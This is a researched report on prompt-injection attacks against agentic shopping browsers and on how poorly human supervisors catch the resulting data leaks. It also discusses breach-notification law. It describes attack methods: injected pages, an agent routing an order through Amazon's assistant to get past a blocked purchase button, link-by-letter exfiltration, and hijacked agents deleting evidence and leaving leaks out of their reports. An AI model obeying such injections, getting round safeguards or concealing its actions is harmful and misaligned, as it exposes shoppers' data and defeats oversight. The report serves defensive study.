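Conventional browsers keep websites apart with the same-origin policy, which dates from 1995. If someone has a bank's website and a malicious website open at once, the policy stops the malicious site from reading the bank's page. It also applies when one site's page is embedded in another's, as many advertisements are. An agent that reads both pages can carry information between them.

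In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested how far seven browsers let this happen. They built test websites and tried each browser on them by hand in January and February 2026. ChatGPT Atlas has two rows in the table because its Agent Mode, which can act on pages, behaved differently from its ordinary chat.

| Browser | Reads another site's page embedded in this one | Reads what the user has typed into a page | Types into a page when the user asks | Types when the page asks |
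|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes, if logged in | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary chat | No | Yes | With permission | With permission |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes | Yes, in Auto Browse mode | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Brave Leo AI | No | No | No | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No | No |
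| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

The browsers most useful to a shopper also expose the most user data. An agent has to type into pages to fill in a delivery form, so the three browsers that couldn't type at all would be little use for buying anything. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome could read passwords that the screen showed as dots.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out a full data theft only on Atlas in Agent Mode. In one attack, a page stole the contents of another site's page embedded in it, and in another, the embedded page stole from the page around it. The second attack is more worrying for shopping because a malicious advertisement could in principle read the page that displays it. For Claude for Chrome, Gemini and Comet, they showed that the agent had the necessary access, but they had no working injection.

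The researchers did not try to write a strong injection. They tested whether an agent would obey a page by having the user ask it to do what the page said, which gives the page far more authority than a request to buy a coffee grinder does. Atlas complied and the other three refused. A "no" in the last column therefore means that a simple attempt failed, and Zenity had already shown that a more elaborate one could succeed against Comet. The study examined access rather than concealment, so it adds little about what a victim would see.

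An agent's memory can also carry data between sites. Near the end of the experiments, the researchers asked Comet which animals a fictional person named Alice liked. It answered with a list gathered from different test pages it had visited. An agent with such a memory might still have a shopper's address from one shop when it reads a malicious review in another.

Brave, Google and Microsoft engaged with the findings. OpenAI declined the report because it lacked a complete prompt injection attack, although the paper describes the Atlas theft as a full proof of concept. The paper lists Anthropic, Firefox and Perplexity as not having replied, but a later University of Washington news release says Perplexity declined. Microsoft gifts partly funded the research, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner considered Edge one of the safer browsers. There is no obvious sign of favouritism, since they also reported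 that Edge's agent was the only one to read several tabs from different sites without asking.

### Passwords handed over to win a game

In June 2026, the browser security company LayerX published a test of six products: Atlas, Comet, Claude's Chrome extension and three smaller browsers called Fellou, Genspark and Sigma. The user asked the agent to solve a puzzle on a web page. The puzzle rewarded wrong answers, which taught the agent that normal rules didn't apply. The final step led it to copy login details from the user's work account on GitHub, the code-sharing site, and hand them over. All six agents did so, though the login details were fake ones that LayerX had put in a test file. The simulation trick from Gray Swan's competition relies on a similar idea.

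The agent openly reported the step that leaked the password and celebrated winning the game. A user who read the report could have changed the password at once, if they realised that the winning answer was a real password. The contrast with the 1Password attack again fits Lee and colleagues' explanation, because this leak came almost at the end of the run, when the agent had no other task to return to. The agent also had a simpler reason to report the step, because it treated copying the text as part of the game the user had asked it to play.

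According to LayerX, OpenAI fixed the problem, Anthropic's patch failed, and Perplexity closed the report without acting on it. The three smaller companies never responded. LayerX does not say how many times it tried the attack on each product, so "six out of six" means the attack worked at least once on each.

### Personal details spelled out through links

Claude's chat product can remember facts from earlier conversations and open web pages. Anthropic had anticipated that an attacker might try to make Claude put those facts into a web address and load it, so the web-fetching tool opened only exact addresses that the user had entered or a web search had returned.

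Ayush Paul got around this rule because the tool could also follow links on pages it had already opened (Willison, 2026). He built a website for a fake coffee shop with a separate link for each letter. An injected instruction led Claude to spell out the user's name, home city and employer to Paul's server by following one link after another. Claude did this successfully at least once, whereas Lan and colleagues' small model became unreliable when it had to send a secret in four pieces.

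The blogger dyb writes in *The Read-Only Lie* that Paul published the attack on July 9, 2026. Anthropic confirmed the problem but paid no reward, saying it had already found the gap internally. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links inside pages it had fetched, a fix that users do not have to switch on. Willison does not describe what Claude told the user, so it is unclear whether the attack was hidden from the user.

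Other products have leaked data through destinations that their makers trusted, a weakness that Lan and colleagues acknowledged in their own allowlist. Willison records two examples from January 2026. In one, Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works with a user's files, could by default contact only a short list of addresses. The list included Anthropic's own service, so the security company PromptArmor could make the agent upload the user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. In the other, when a user asked the email assistant Superhuman to summarise recent mail, it sent the contents of dozens of messages to an attacker's Google Form. The company treated this as urgent and fixed it.

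### An Amazon order for the attacker

Zenity's next demonstrations, in August 2026, included one on Amazon. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* reports that a comment on the social network X led Atlas to go to Amazon, put items in the cart, and change the delivery address to the attacker's. Atlas was blocked from pressing the final purchase button, but it got around this by asking Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order.

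The shopper in the coffee grinder example had the chance to approve a purchase, but here the agent got past that step without the user. The user would still discover the theft quickly, because Amazon would have a record of the order and the user would have to pay for it.

The attack on Claude's Chrome extension was better hidden. The user asked for a summary of their latest emails, one of which contained an injected instruction. Claude ran the attacker's code, which copied the inbox and silently sent it to an outside server. An inbox usually contains order confirmations, so this attack could expose a person's name, address and purchases from many shops. SecurityWeek does not describe the summary the user received.

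OpenAI acknowledged the findings, but SecurityWeek reports that the attack has no easy patch because it uses the browser's main function, which is to read pages and act across the sites where the user is logged in. Anthropic classified the reports as "informative", a label companies generally use when they see no need for an immediate fix. Both attacks still worked when Zenity published them, according to SecurityWeek.

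OpenAI had scheduled Atlas to stop working on August 9, and The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) reports that Atlas's agentic browsing was moving into the ChatGPT desktop app. The Atlas results therefore concern a retired product, and new tests would be needed to determine whether the app has the same weaknesses.

### How much weight the demonstrations can bear

Published demonstrations show the attempts that worked. Zenity says it set up one Google account as the attacker and another as the victim, then refined its invitation until the attack worked on Comet across a wide range of ordinary requests. It doesn't report how many versions failed. Leaving out the failures would be a serious flaw in an estimate of how often agents leak data, but a real attacker can also refine an invitation on test accounts and send the victim only the final version.

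Most of the finders also have a commercial interest in the attacks they report. Brave makes a competing browser, and Zenity and LayerX sell protection against this kind of attack. That gives them an incentive to pick dramatic targets, such as a password vault, and to give their findings memorable names. Inventing results would be harder, because the companies they accuse can check them. Perplexity reproduced the file theft, and Anthropic confirmed the web-fetching leak, so those two cases have support beyond the finder's own report. LayerX's results on the three browsers whose makers never replied have less support.

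In January 2026, the security consultancy Trail of Bits published working attacks on agentic browsers, including data theft, in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*. The report left out the product names because the companies had declined to coordinate the disclosure, so readers can't tell whether their own browser was among those tested.

### Injected instructions on public websites

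Researchers wrote all of these attacks themselves, but other people are also planting such text on the web, where Khodayari and colleagues confirmed thousands of cases. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026), a paper on securing agentic browsers, cites two company reports on injections found in the wild, one from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, and one from Google's security blog.

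Injected instructions have also turned up in real use. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) is a set of test pages for programs that try to detect injections. It consists mainly of injections observed in systems that people were using, while most such test sets rely on attacks that researchers made up.

None of this amounts to a count of attempted thefts. Anyone who wants to influence an AI system can plant an instruction, including a shop that would like a flattering summary of its own products. For a shopper to lose data, several things have to happen in turn. Let $I$ mean that the agent reads an injected instruction during a purchase, $D$ that the instruction seeks the shopper's data, $O$ that the agent obeys, and $A$ that the data reaches the attacker. Then

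$$P(\text{leak}) = P(I) \times P(D \mid I) \times P(O \mid D) \times P(A \mid O)$$

A web survey helps with the first two factors, but the share of web pages with an injection is not the same as the share of purchases that encounter one, because shoppers visit a few large shops far more than the rest of the web. A malicious review on one popular product could affect more purchases than injections on thousands of pages that few shoppers visit.

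Laboratory tests help estimate the third factor, but their results vary greatly with the model and the attack. Demonstrations on commercial products show only that the last two factors are above zero for some products.

Multiplying figures from such different studies would produce a number with no clear meaning. The equation is more useful for identifying missing data, mainly how often shopping agents come across instructions to disclose personal data. The companies that run the agents are best placed to measure this.

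Surveys can also miss attacks. Paul's fake coffee shop showed its injected instruction only to Claude, so a person or an ordinary web crawler would have found a harmless site. Zenity's calendar invitations and emails were private, so no survey of public pages could have found them. Counts of the instructions found on the web could therefore understate the number of attacks while overstating the number of thieves.

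OpenAI has some of the missing information because it runs agents for a very large number of people. In December 2025, it wrote that it was discovering new attack strategies internally before they appeared in the wild. If that was true, OpenAI was ahead of the attackers it could see, but attacks that leave the user's task undisturbed are harder for it to spot. OpenAI also has an interest in reassuring customers.

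### Known victims

None of these demonstrations involved a shopper losing data to a real attacker. Roesner and Kohlbrenner used their own accounts and test websites, Zenity acted as both attacker and victim in the calendar attack, and LayerX stole a file it had planted.

Counting entries in lists of AI incidents would not give a count of victims, because the entries can present demonstrations as real harm. The OECD runs a monitor that collects news reports about AI and summarises them automatically. One entry, *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026), describes Zenity's August findings as "causing significant harm to users' privacy and property", although they were demonstrations. Another, *BioShocking Exploit Exposes Major Security Flaws in AI Browsers* (2026), credits LayerX's game to both LayerX and the University of Washington,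 whose researchers had run a separate study with a different attack.

A lack of reported victims would not be very reassuring either. Suppose that $n$ shoppers have lost their addresses in this way and that each leak has a probability $r$ of ever becoming public. If the leaks are independent, the chance that nobody hears about any of them is

$$(1 - r)^n$$

With 500 leaks and a one-in-a-thousand chance of each becoming public, the chance that none becomes public is about 61%. These numbers are invented, but a low value of $r$ is realistic. The shopper would have to notice that someone had misused their address, then work out that the agent had leaked it and not one of the many shops, couriers and mailing lists that also have it. The coffee grinder purchase would give them no reason to suspect a leak, because the order and confirmation would be correct and the grinder would arrive.

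A lack of reports is stronger evidence against attacks that victims can see than against hidden data leaks. If criminals were often using agents to order goods on other people's Amazon accounts, customers would dispute the charges, and banks and Amazon would notice the pattern. A copied address produces no charge to dispute. The evidence would be in the agent's trace, in the record of its outbound requests, or on the attacker's server, and the shopper normally sees none of these. A company that keeps traces could search them for such leaks, either on its own initiative or because breach-reporting law gives it a reason to.

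## What people notice when they supervise an agent

Many agents let users watch them work and ask for approval before important steps, so a shopper might catch a leak as it happens. No published study appears to have tested this directly by having people supervise an agent that completes a purchase while secretly sending their data elsewhere. In the closest experiment, a hijacked email agent leaked private information, and only 9% of people noticed anything odd. Alerts that interrupted their work raised this to 15%. In other studies, people who approved or rejected individual requests did better, but they still approved between 24% and 67% of the requests that broke or went beyond the user's instructions.

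### Leaks that people could read

*Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (Zhang, Guo and Li, 2024) tested whether people object to a leak they can see. Each of the 300 participants imagined one of six situations, such as answering a message from their mother about work, and wrote a reply. They then read an agent's reply, which contained private information such as confidential details about their employer, and said which reply they preferred. The researchers did not mention privacy until participants had chosen.

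Nearly half the participants (48%) preferred the agent's reply or thought both were good. Participants then rated how harmful each disclosure would be. On average, their own replies revealed 15.7% of the items they rated as harmful, compared with 55.0% for the replies they chose. The 55.0% figure counts "both good" as accepting the agent's reply, which is reasonable because an agent would normally send its reply unless the user objected. Without those answers, the figure falls to 38.4%. Only 85 participants (28%) rejected the agent's reply and gave privacy as a reason. Most of the others judged the replies on qualities such as tone and wording.

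The study had no attacker, and the researchers picked situations in which the agent had leaked something, so it measures how well people notice leaks, not how often agents leak. The participants had an easier job than the coffee grinder shopper because the leak was in the text in front of them and they had just thought about what to share while writing their own reply.

People can fall for the same text that fools an agent. In *The Obvious Invisible Threat* (2025), Chen, Ma and colleagues added privacy-policy pop-ups to pages from 19 real websites. The policies contained injected instructions to hand over sensitive data that the task didn't need, with a false justification. Depending on the model, agents obeyed in 18–74% of tasks. When 39 people did the same tasks by hand, 38 accepted the policy and 35 went on to enter the data. A simpler attack added an inappropriate field to a form, such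 as a credit score on a flight page, and 29 of the 39 people filled it in.

Chen and colleagues conclude that human oversight offers limited protection, but nobody in their study supervised an agent. The participants also used invented personal details, and their instructions didn't specify which ones to enter, so they had less reason to withhold information than they would with their own data. The result is still relevant to supervision, because someone who would type a credit score into a flight form seems unlikely to stop an agent from doing it.

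### People working with hijacked agents

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied a situation closer to the shopper's. Its 303 participants worked with agents that an attack had already compromised. Each person did three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, planning a trip or answering email, and could see their chat with the agent and the relevant files or inbox. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual or questionable, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

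Even by this generous measure, only 8.6% of participants noticed anything when their only warning was a disclaimer at the start, and just 2.7% could correctly describe the attack. A reminder beside every response raised the share who noticed something to 20.0%, and alerts that interrupted the work when the agent's output was suspicious raised it to 25.0%. Technical specialists did no better than other participants.

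In the email task, the agent sent private information in an automatic reply and then deleted the evidence. Only 9.3% of people noticed with the disclaimer, and 15% noticed with the interrupting alerts. The paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, but by either one, 15% is only about three to five people. The same alerts worked much better when the agent wrote a poor cover letter, raising the rate from 6.3% to 40%. Li and colleagues suggest that people could check a letter at a glance, but an email exchange took more effort. A shopper would find it even harder to check a web request that never appears on the page.

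### What the shopper can see

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system whose agent works in a browser. Users can edit the agent's plan before it starts. While the agent works, they can watch the browser live, read a list of its actions with summaries, and look back through periodic screenshots. The agent asks for approval before irreversible actions and ends with a final answer. OpenAI's early browser agent, Operator, also offered a live view and asked users to confirm significant actions.

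Products differ in how much control they give users. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's agent mode, which works in a remote browser, had no way to set permissions or to approve or deny actions, and it opened Gmail without asking. OpenAI says it designs its agents to ask before a purchase, so a shopper might still see that one request. The Claude chatbot had a "Needs approval" setting, but it sometimes treated an action, such as creating an email draft, as not needing approval.

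The table shows how each of these displays presents step 4 of the coffee grinder example, when the agent sends the shopper's name and address to the attacker.

| What the shopper can check | Would it reveal the leak? |
|---|---|
| Live browser view | Perhaps briefly, if the request opens a visible page. A request in the background would not appear. |
| List of steps | Only if it gives the full web address or the contents of the form. An entry such as "opened a website" would not be enough. |
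| Screenshots | Only if the software took one while the page was open and the data was visible. |
| Request for approval | Only if the agent has to ask before contacting the outside site. A request to approve the payment comes too late. |
| Final answer | Often not, since agents tend to report on the user's task. |
| The shop's order confirmation | No, because the shop did not send the data. |

A full record of outbound requests would be the most reliable place to look, but none of these displays is designed to provide one. The live view and the list of steps come closest, but both require the shopper to pay attention during the work they wanted to delegate. In the first of three small studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, eight of the 12 participants said they would like to do something else while the agent worked and come back to review the result. Many found the list of steps too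 long and repetitive to review comfortably.

The log can also be wrong. One participant asked the agent to add food to a restaurant order. The log showed three added items and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser contained only two.

Even a shopper who watches closely can't undo the leak, because the agent has already sent the data by the time the strange page appears. But they would know about it and could stop the agent before it sent anything else.

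### How often people approve the wrong request

An approval prompt can prevent a leak if the agent asks about the right action and the user refuses. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) measured refusals among people who did not work in software. The participants supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and small purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount.

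The 34 people who had to decide on every action approved, on average, 40% of the seven excessive actions. They spent about eight seconds on each decision. Most (88%) let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many users might welcome. They approved 32% of the other six. About a third let the agent read private messages or bank transactions, and a fifth let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

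People who saw fewer prompts did not refuse more often. Yan had another 35 people set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Most chose to be asked each time. The group saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of prompts, because this group saw prompts only where their own rules called for them and some members were recruited later. Still, it suggests that seeing fewer prompts doesn't guarantee careful decisions.

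That study had no attacker either. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) did include requests from agents that had followed injected instructions. Its 80 participants each judged 12 requests involving email, documents or purchasing for an organisation, and half the requests were unsafe. Each row of the table covers 20 people.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
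|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information clearly helped, but people took about twice as long to decide. The benefit of the final arrangement is less certain. After adjustment, people who saw it approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests than those who saw the log, but the plausible range is from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more.

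The unsafe approval rates could be higher in real use. People have good reason to be suspicious when half of all requests are malicious, but a real shopper might approve hundreds of harmless requests before seeing a malicious one.

### Habit and fatigue

The best evidence of habituation comes from programmers, whose agents may ask for permission far more often than a shopping agent does. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said that their care had slipped as prompts grew familiar, and that they sometimes approved actions without review when short of time. The study did not measure how their approval rates changed.

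*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of them, users had switched on automatic approval, some because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 reports, including some of those 80, the prompt gave the user too little information, typically showing a command without its effect. These figures are shares of reports, so they don't measure how often users in general approve harmful actions.

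It's unclear how far this applies to shopping. An agent that asks only before payment might show one prompt per purchase, which would hardly tire the shopper, but that prompt would not have caught the leak in the coffee grinder example. The agent would have had to ask before sending data to unfamiliar sites. Comparing products across many small shops could then produce a lot of similar prompts, nearly all of them harmless, and the shopper might start to treat them the way programmers treat theirs.

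### Why a harmful request can look routine

An approval prompt usually describes the agent's next action, but the reason to refuse may lie in an earlier step. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. An injected instruction makes the agent copy the full invoice data into a report, and the agent then asks the user for permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so a user who sees only that request has no reason to object.

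A shopper faces a similar problem. An order requires a name and address, so a request to send them doesn't stand out as a request for a password might. To notice the leak, the shopper would have to know that the site receiving them had no role in the purchase. Real purchases often involve payment companies, couriers and discount schemes with unfamiliar names, and the injected instruction in the coffee grinder example presents the outside site as part of placing the order. If the agent treats the site that way, it may also describe the request that way to the shopper.

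People are used to odd additions on shopping sites. In *SusBench* (2025), 29 people used websites to which researchers had added manipulative features such as pop-ups, protection plans and promotional offers. When the researchers asked afterwards, 25 said they had thought the features came from the websites themselves.

A supervisor can watch every click an agent makes and still miss a disclosure, because the clicks can look like ordinary navigation. In browser tests by Shahriar and colleagues, agents revealed private facts through the options they chose on a website. When the fact was the user's role in a trade union, they chose the revealing option in 90.3% of sessions. The attack that spelled out a Claude user's details by following one link per letter would be just as hard to judge from a prompt about any single link.

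### Errors that supervision does catch

People are much better at noticing a wrong result than a hidden action. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, found that 70% of people shopping for themselves noticed and corrected an obvious mismatch, such as an extra item in the cart. People supervising an agent almost always checked its work when it explicitly asked them to, for example before placing an order. Asking for approval before payment could therefore prevent many wrong purchases, which matters because most of the successful attacks on users in the StakeBench shop led to wrong purchases or altered orders.

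Supervision may also prevent some disclosures. Tang and colleagues had 22 people do eight tasks alone and eight while watching recordings of Operator, on websites with manipulative designs but no injected instructions. When a site tried to force the user to disclose information, people avoided it 25% of the time when alone and 50% when supervising. With about 11 people per task in each condition, the difference is only a few people. Avoidance was higher with supervision for ten of the 16 kinds of manipulation, lower for two and 100% in both conditions for four.

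The supervisors often succeeded without recognising the manipulation, by stopping the agent when it did something unexpected. A shopper could do the same if an unfamiliar page appeared. But watching the agent also narrowed the supervisors' attention to what it was doing. One supervisor said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Supervisors reported noticing slightly fewer manipulations than people working alone, and several missed actions because they were switching between the agent's written plan and the browser.

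Results from Hossain and colleagues and from the interrupting alerts suggest that better displays could help. However, an alert that appears only when something is suspicious depends on software that can already detect the problem. A clearer display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed one that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Their 12 participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Warnings had a similar effect on some people who worked with hijacked agents. Those who missed the attack often trusted the agent more afterwards, and several said the alerts had made them feel safer.

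## Privacy harms and the duty to report a leak nobody saw

A shopper who misses a leak while the agent is working might still learn of it later if a company finds it and tells them. European and US laws require companies to report many data breaches, but these duties generally start when a company discovers the breach. The shopper, the shop and the agent's maker may all miss a well-hidden leak. Until someone notices it, the shopper can't take steps to limit the damage.

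### What an agent can reach

An agent in the user's everyday browser may be able to reach everything in this table, but an agent without the user's logins may have only the delivery and payment details.

| Data | How the agent gets it | What a thief could do | What the shopper could do, if they knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, address, phone number | The delivery requires them | Send convincing fake delivery messages, or stalk the shopper | Treat unexpected messages with suspicion |
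| Card details | The user supplies them for checkout | Buy things | Cancel the card and dispute the charges |
| Order history | It is in the user's shop account | Pose as the shop's staff, or work out private facts | Very little |
| Email | The user is logged in to a mailbox | Reset passwords and read private messages | Secure the account, though the thief keeps any copies |
| Saved passwords | The agent can open a password manager | Take over accounts | Change the passwords |
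| Health or family facts | The agent sees them in messages or infers them from purchases | Blackmail or embarrass the shopper | Very little |

A card saved with the shop is safer than one the agent types in. Shops normally display only the last four digits, so a hijacked agent could buy things with the card but not copy its number.

A name and address can make a scam more believable, even though they seem harmless because so many companies already have them. The US Federal Trade Commission reported that people lost $470 million in 2024 to scams that began with a text message, most commonly one about a fake delivery problem. Someone who planted an instruction in a coffee grinder's reviews would know the victim's address, roughly what they were buying, and when.

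A personal detail can make phishing much more effective. In *Social Phishing*, Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues (2007) sent university students an email asking them to log in to a fake site. When the email seemed to come from a friend, 72% entered their password, compared with 16% when it seemed to come from a stranger at the same university. The experiment used friendships, so the size of the effect may be different for leaked addresses or orders.

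Identity theft often requires more than an address. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics estimated that 23.9 million people, or 9% of US residents aged 16 or older, were victims of identity theft in 2021. Most cases involved existing accounts, such as bank or credit card accounts. A thief opening a new account would usually need something like the date of birth and Social Security number that F-Secure's shopping agent gave to a phishing page.

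### Why a stolen address is unlike a false charge

A false charge leaves a record that the victim can check, and the law provides a way to recover the money. Under US federal law, a credit card holder has 60 days after the statement to dispute a charge in writing, and owes at most $50 for unauthorised use. In the EU, a customer normally has up to 13 months to report an unauthorised payment, and the bank must generally refund it by the end of the next business day.

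Unit 42 describes a hypothetical attack in which a shopping agent secretly adds a gift card to an order. A shopper who sees only the total might approve it, but would probably notice the charge on their bank statement. The bank could then reverse the payment at the retailer's expense, which gives the retailer a reason to look for the attack. A leaked address costs the retailer nothing, and the person it harms doesn't know about the leak.

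A hijacked agent can complicate even a payment dispute. Under the US rules for debit cards, a payment does not count as unauthorised if the customer gave their card or login to the person who made it. It is unclear how this exception applies to an agent that was following a stranger's instructions. Signed records of what the shopper approved could help settle such disputes, but they would not help with a stolen address, because a refund cannot undo the leak. Even if the attacker deleted their copy, the shopper could not be sure nobody else had one.

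### Health facts and other people's data

Purchases can reveal facts that the shopper never told the shop. In October 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the *Lindenapotheke* case that the details customers enter when they order pharmacy-only medicines online are health data, even if the medicine needs no prescription. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives such data extra protection. The ruling did not cover products such as the glucose test strips in Roh and colleagues' example, although an order for them also reveals something about the buyer's health.

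The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says an agent may infer health facts and use them even when its task has nothing to do with health. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks* advises organisations to assess this possibility in advance. Shoppers would struggle to do the same, because they may not know what the agent has inferred.

Some of the data belongs to other people. If the coffee grinder is a gift, the agent has the recipient's name and address, and an attacker who steals them has harmed someone who never chose to use an agent. The recipient sees a parcel arrive and has even less reason than the shopper to suspect a leak. An agent with access to email could expose many more people. Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads EU privacy supervision of many large technology companies. Its *DPC statement on AI agents* (December 4, 2026)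 notes that people who write to someone with such an agent are unlikely to know that it can read their messages.

### How concealment adds to the harm

When Comet copied a password from 1Password and reported only on the user's meeting, the user had no reason to change the password. The attacker could have used the login for as long as it worked. With an ordinary breach notice, the user could have changed the password the same day.

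An unaware user will also keep using the agent. They may give it a new card or address, and the agent may read the same malicious review again. The ICO warns that agents are designed to work with little human involvement, so harm may last longer before anyone notices and corrects it.

If fraud does follow, the victim will struggle to trace it to the purchase. In the Bureau of Justice Statistics' survey for 2014, most victims of identity theft did not know how the offender had obtained their information. There are also many other possible sources, since organisations notified each Spanish citizen of four breaches on average in 2025, according to *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) by the AEPD, Spain's privacy regulator.

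An unnoticed leak also weakens the victim's legal position. Article 82 of the GDPR gives people a right to compensation, but the Court of Justice requires them to show a violation of the regulation, actual damage and a causal link between the two. A shopper who doesn't know about the leak can't show that it caused later fraud.

### When the GDPR requires a report

Article 4(12) of the GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to its unauthorised disclosure or access. The coffee grinder leak was clearly an unauthorised disclosure. Whether it was also a breach of security is less clear, because nobody broke into a computer and the agent sent the address using access that the shopper had given it.

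An example in the 2021 guidelines of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, suggests that deception is enough for a breach. Someone phones a telecoms company, poses as a customer and has that customer's bills sent to a new email address. The caller passes the company's identity check, so the employee follows the normal procedure. The Board treats this as a high-risk breach, partly because the bills could help a stalker, and says the company must tell both the regulator and the customer. Tricking an agent is similar to tricking an employee, although the guidelines do not discuss agents. The customer discovered the problem when the bills stopped arriving, but the coffee grinder shopper receives everything they expect and so has no such warning.

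Under Article 33, the controller, the organisation responsible for the data, must report a breach to the regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. It need not report a breach that is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Article 34 requires the controller to tell the affected people as well if the risk to them is likely to be high. That notice must explain in plain language what happened, the likely consequences and what the controller is doing about it.

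A leaked name and address could fall on either side of these thresholds. The Board's later guidelines on breach notification say that disclosing someone's name and address would not normally cause substantial damage, but they warn of very severe consequences if a birth parent learns where an adoptive family lives. They also say that a list of customers who receive regular deliveries may not be very sensitive, but a list of customers who have paused their deliveries while on holiday would be useful to burglars. The controller therefore has to judge the risk from circumstances it may know little about.

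### Maker, shop or user

Article 4(7) of the GDPR defines the controller as whoever decides, alone or with others, the purposes and means of using the data. A processor handles data on the controller's behalf and must tell the controller about any breach it discovers. How these roles apply to a consumer's shopping agent is only partly settled.

The GDPR does not apply to people who use data for purely personal or household purposes, so a shopper who buys a grinder for their own kitchen, or for a friend's, has no duty to report a leak. Companies that provide the tools are not covered by this exemption.

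The shop is a controller for its own customer accounts and orders, so it is responsible for securing those records. But in the coffee grinder example, the agent's browser sent the address straight to the attacker, and the shop only displayed the malicious review. The shop's responsibility would be clearer if the agent had posted the address in a product review, as agents did in the StakeBench experiment, because the shop would then be publishing the address.

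The duty to report is hardest to settle for the agent's maker. The AEPD's guidelines cover agents that organisations use. If a company hires an outside agent service to handle its customers' data, the company is the controller and the service is its processor. So when an office worker buys supplies through such an agent, the employer has the duty to report a leak. But the guidelines explicitly exclude domestic use.

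There is a good argument for treating the maker of a consumer agent as a controller, because it decides how the agent works, what it remembers, where the data goes and which safeguards apply. If the maker were only a processor for an exempt shopper, no controller would have to report the leak, even though the law is meant to protect people like the shopper. The argument against is that the shopper chooses the purpose of the task and supplies the data.

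Whether an agent's maker should be responsible may depend on the product's design. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that when a user asks Comet to find something on Amazon, Comet sends screenshots of the browser view to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions. A screenshot of a delivery form could put the shopper's address on those servers. If an agent ran entirely on the user's own computer, its maker might never receive the address, which would weaken the case for holding the maker responsible.

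The ICO also lists the difficulty of assigning these roles among its main concerns about agents. It says that an agent is not a legal entity and that organisations remain responsible for the data they handle. It considers members of the public unlikely to have the skills to govern an agent themselves, so suppliers must make sure that a product is suitable before they sell it. The ICO states in its report that the document is not formal guidance, as Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* points out.

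### If no company becomes aware

The 72-hour period begins only when the controller becomes aware of the breach. According to the European Data Protection Board, a controller is aware once it has a reasonable degree of certainty that a security incident has compromised personal data. The agent's maker might have a trace that records the whole leak, but nobody at the company can get that certainty from a trace they haven't read.

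A regulator could penalise a company for having no reasonable way to find leaks, even if the 72-hour reporting period never began. Article 32 of the GDPR separately requires controllers and processors to take appropriate security measures, and under the regulation's preamble those measures should promptly establish whether a breach has occurred. It is unsettled how much an agent's maker must search through the agent's traces to comply with Article 32.

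A company that received a security research report like Zenity's on Comet could search its traces for the same kind of leak. If it found a real victim, it would be aware of a breach and would have to consider notifying that person.

Keeping an agent's logs creates a privacy risk of its own. The AEPD notes that the logs can contain data about users and other people, and recommends strict limits on how long organisations keep data. It also wants organisations to be able to reconstruct what an agent did. A company that deletes logs quickly has less data to lose, but it may also delete the only evidence of a leak.

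Other duties apply before any leak happens, so they don't depend on anyone noticing one. The GDPR allows controllers to use only the data that a purpose requires, and the ICO says that organisations should not give an agent access to information just because it might be useful later. For a shopping agent, this could mean withholding the user's address until checkout. The agent would then usually read an injected instruction in a product review before it had the address, although it might still act on the instruction later.

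### US breach laws

The United States has no general federal breach law for consumer data, but every state has its own, and many cover only listed types of data. California's law covers a person's name combined with details such as a Social Security number, a card number with its security code, or medical information. It also covers a username or email address combined with the password for an online account. Since January 2026, businesses must notify Californians within 30 days of discovering a breach or being informed of one.

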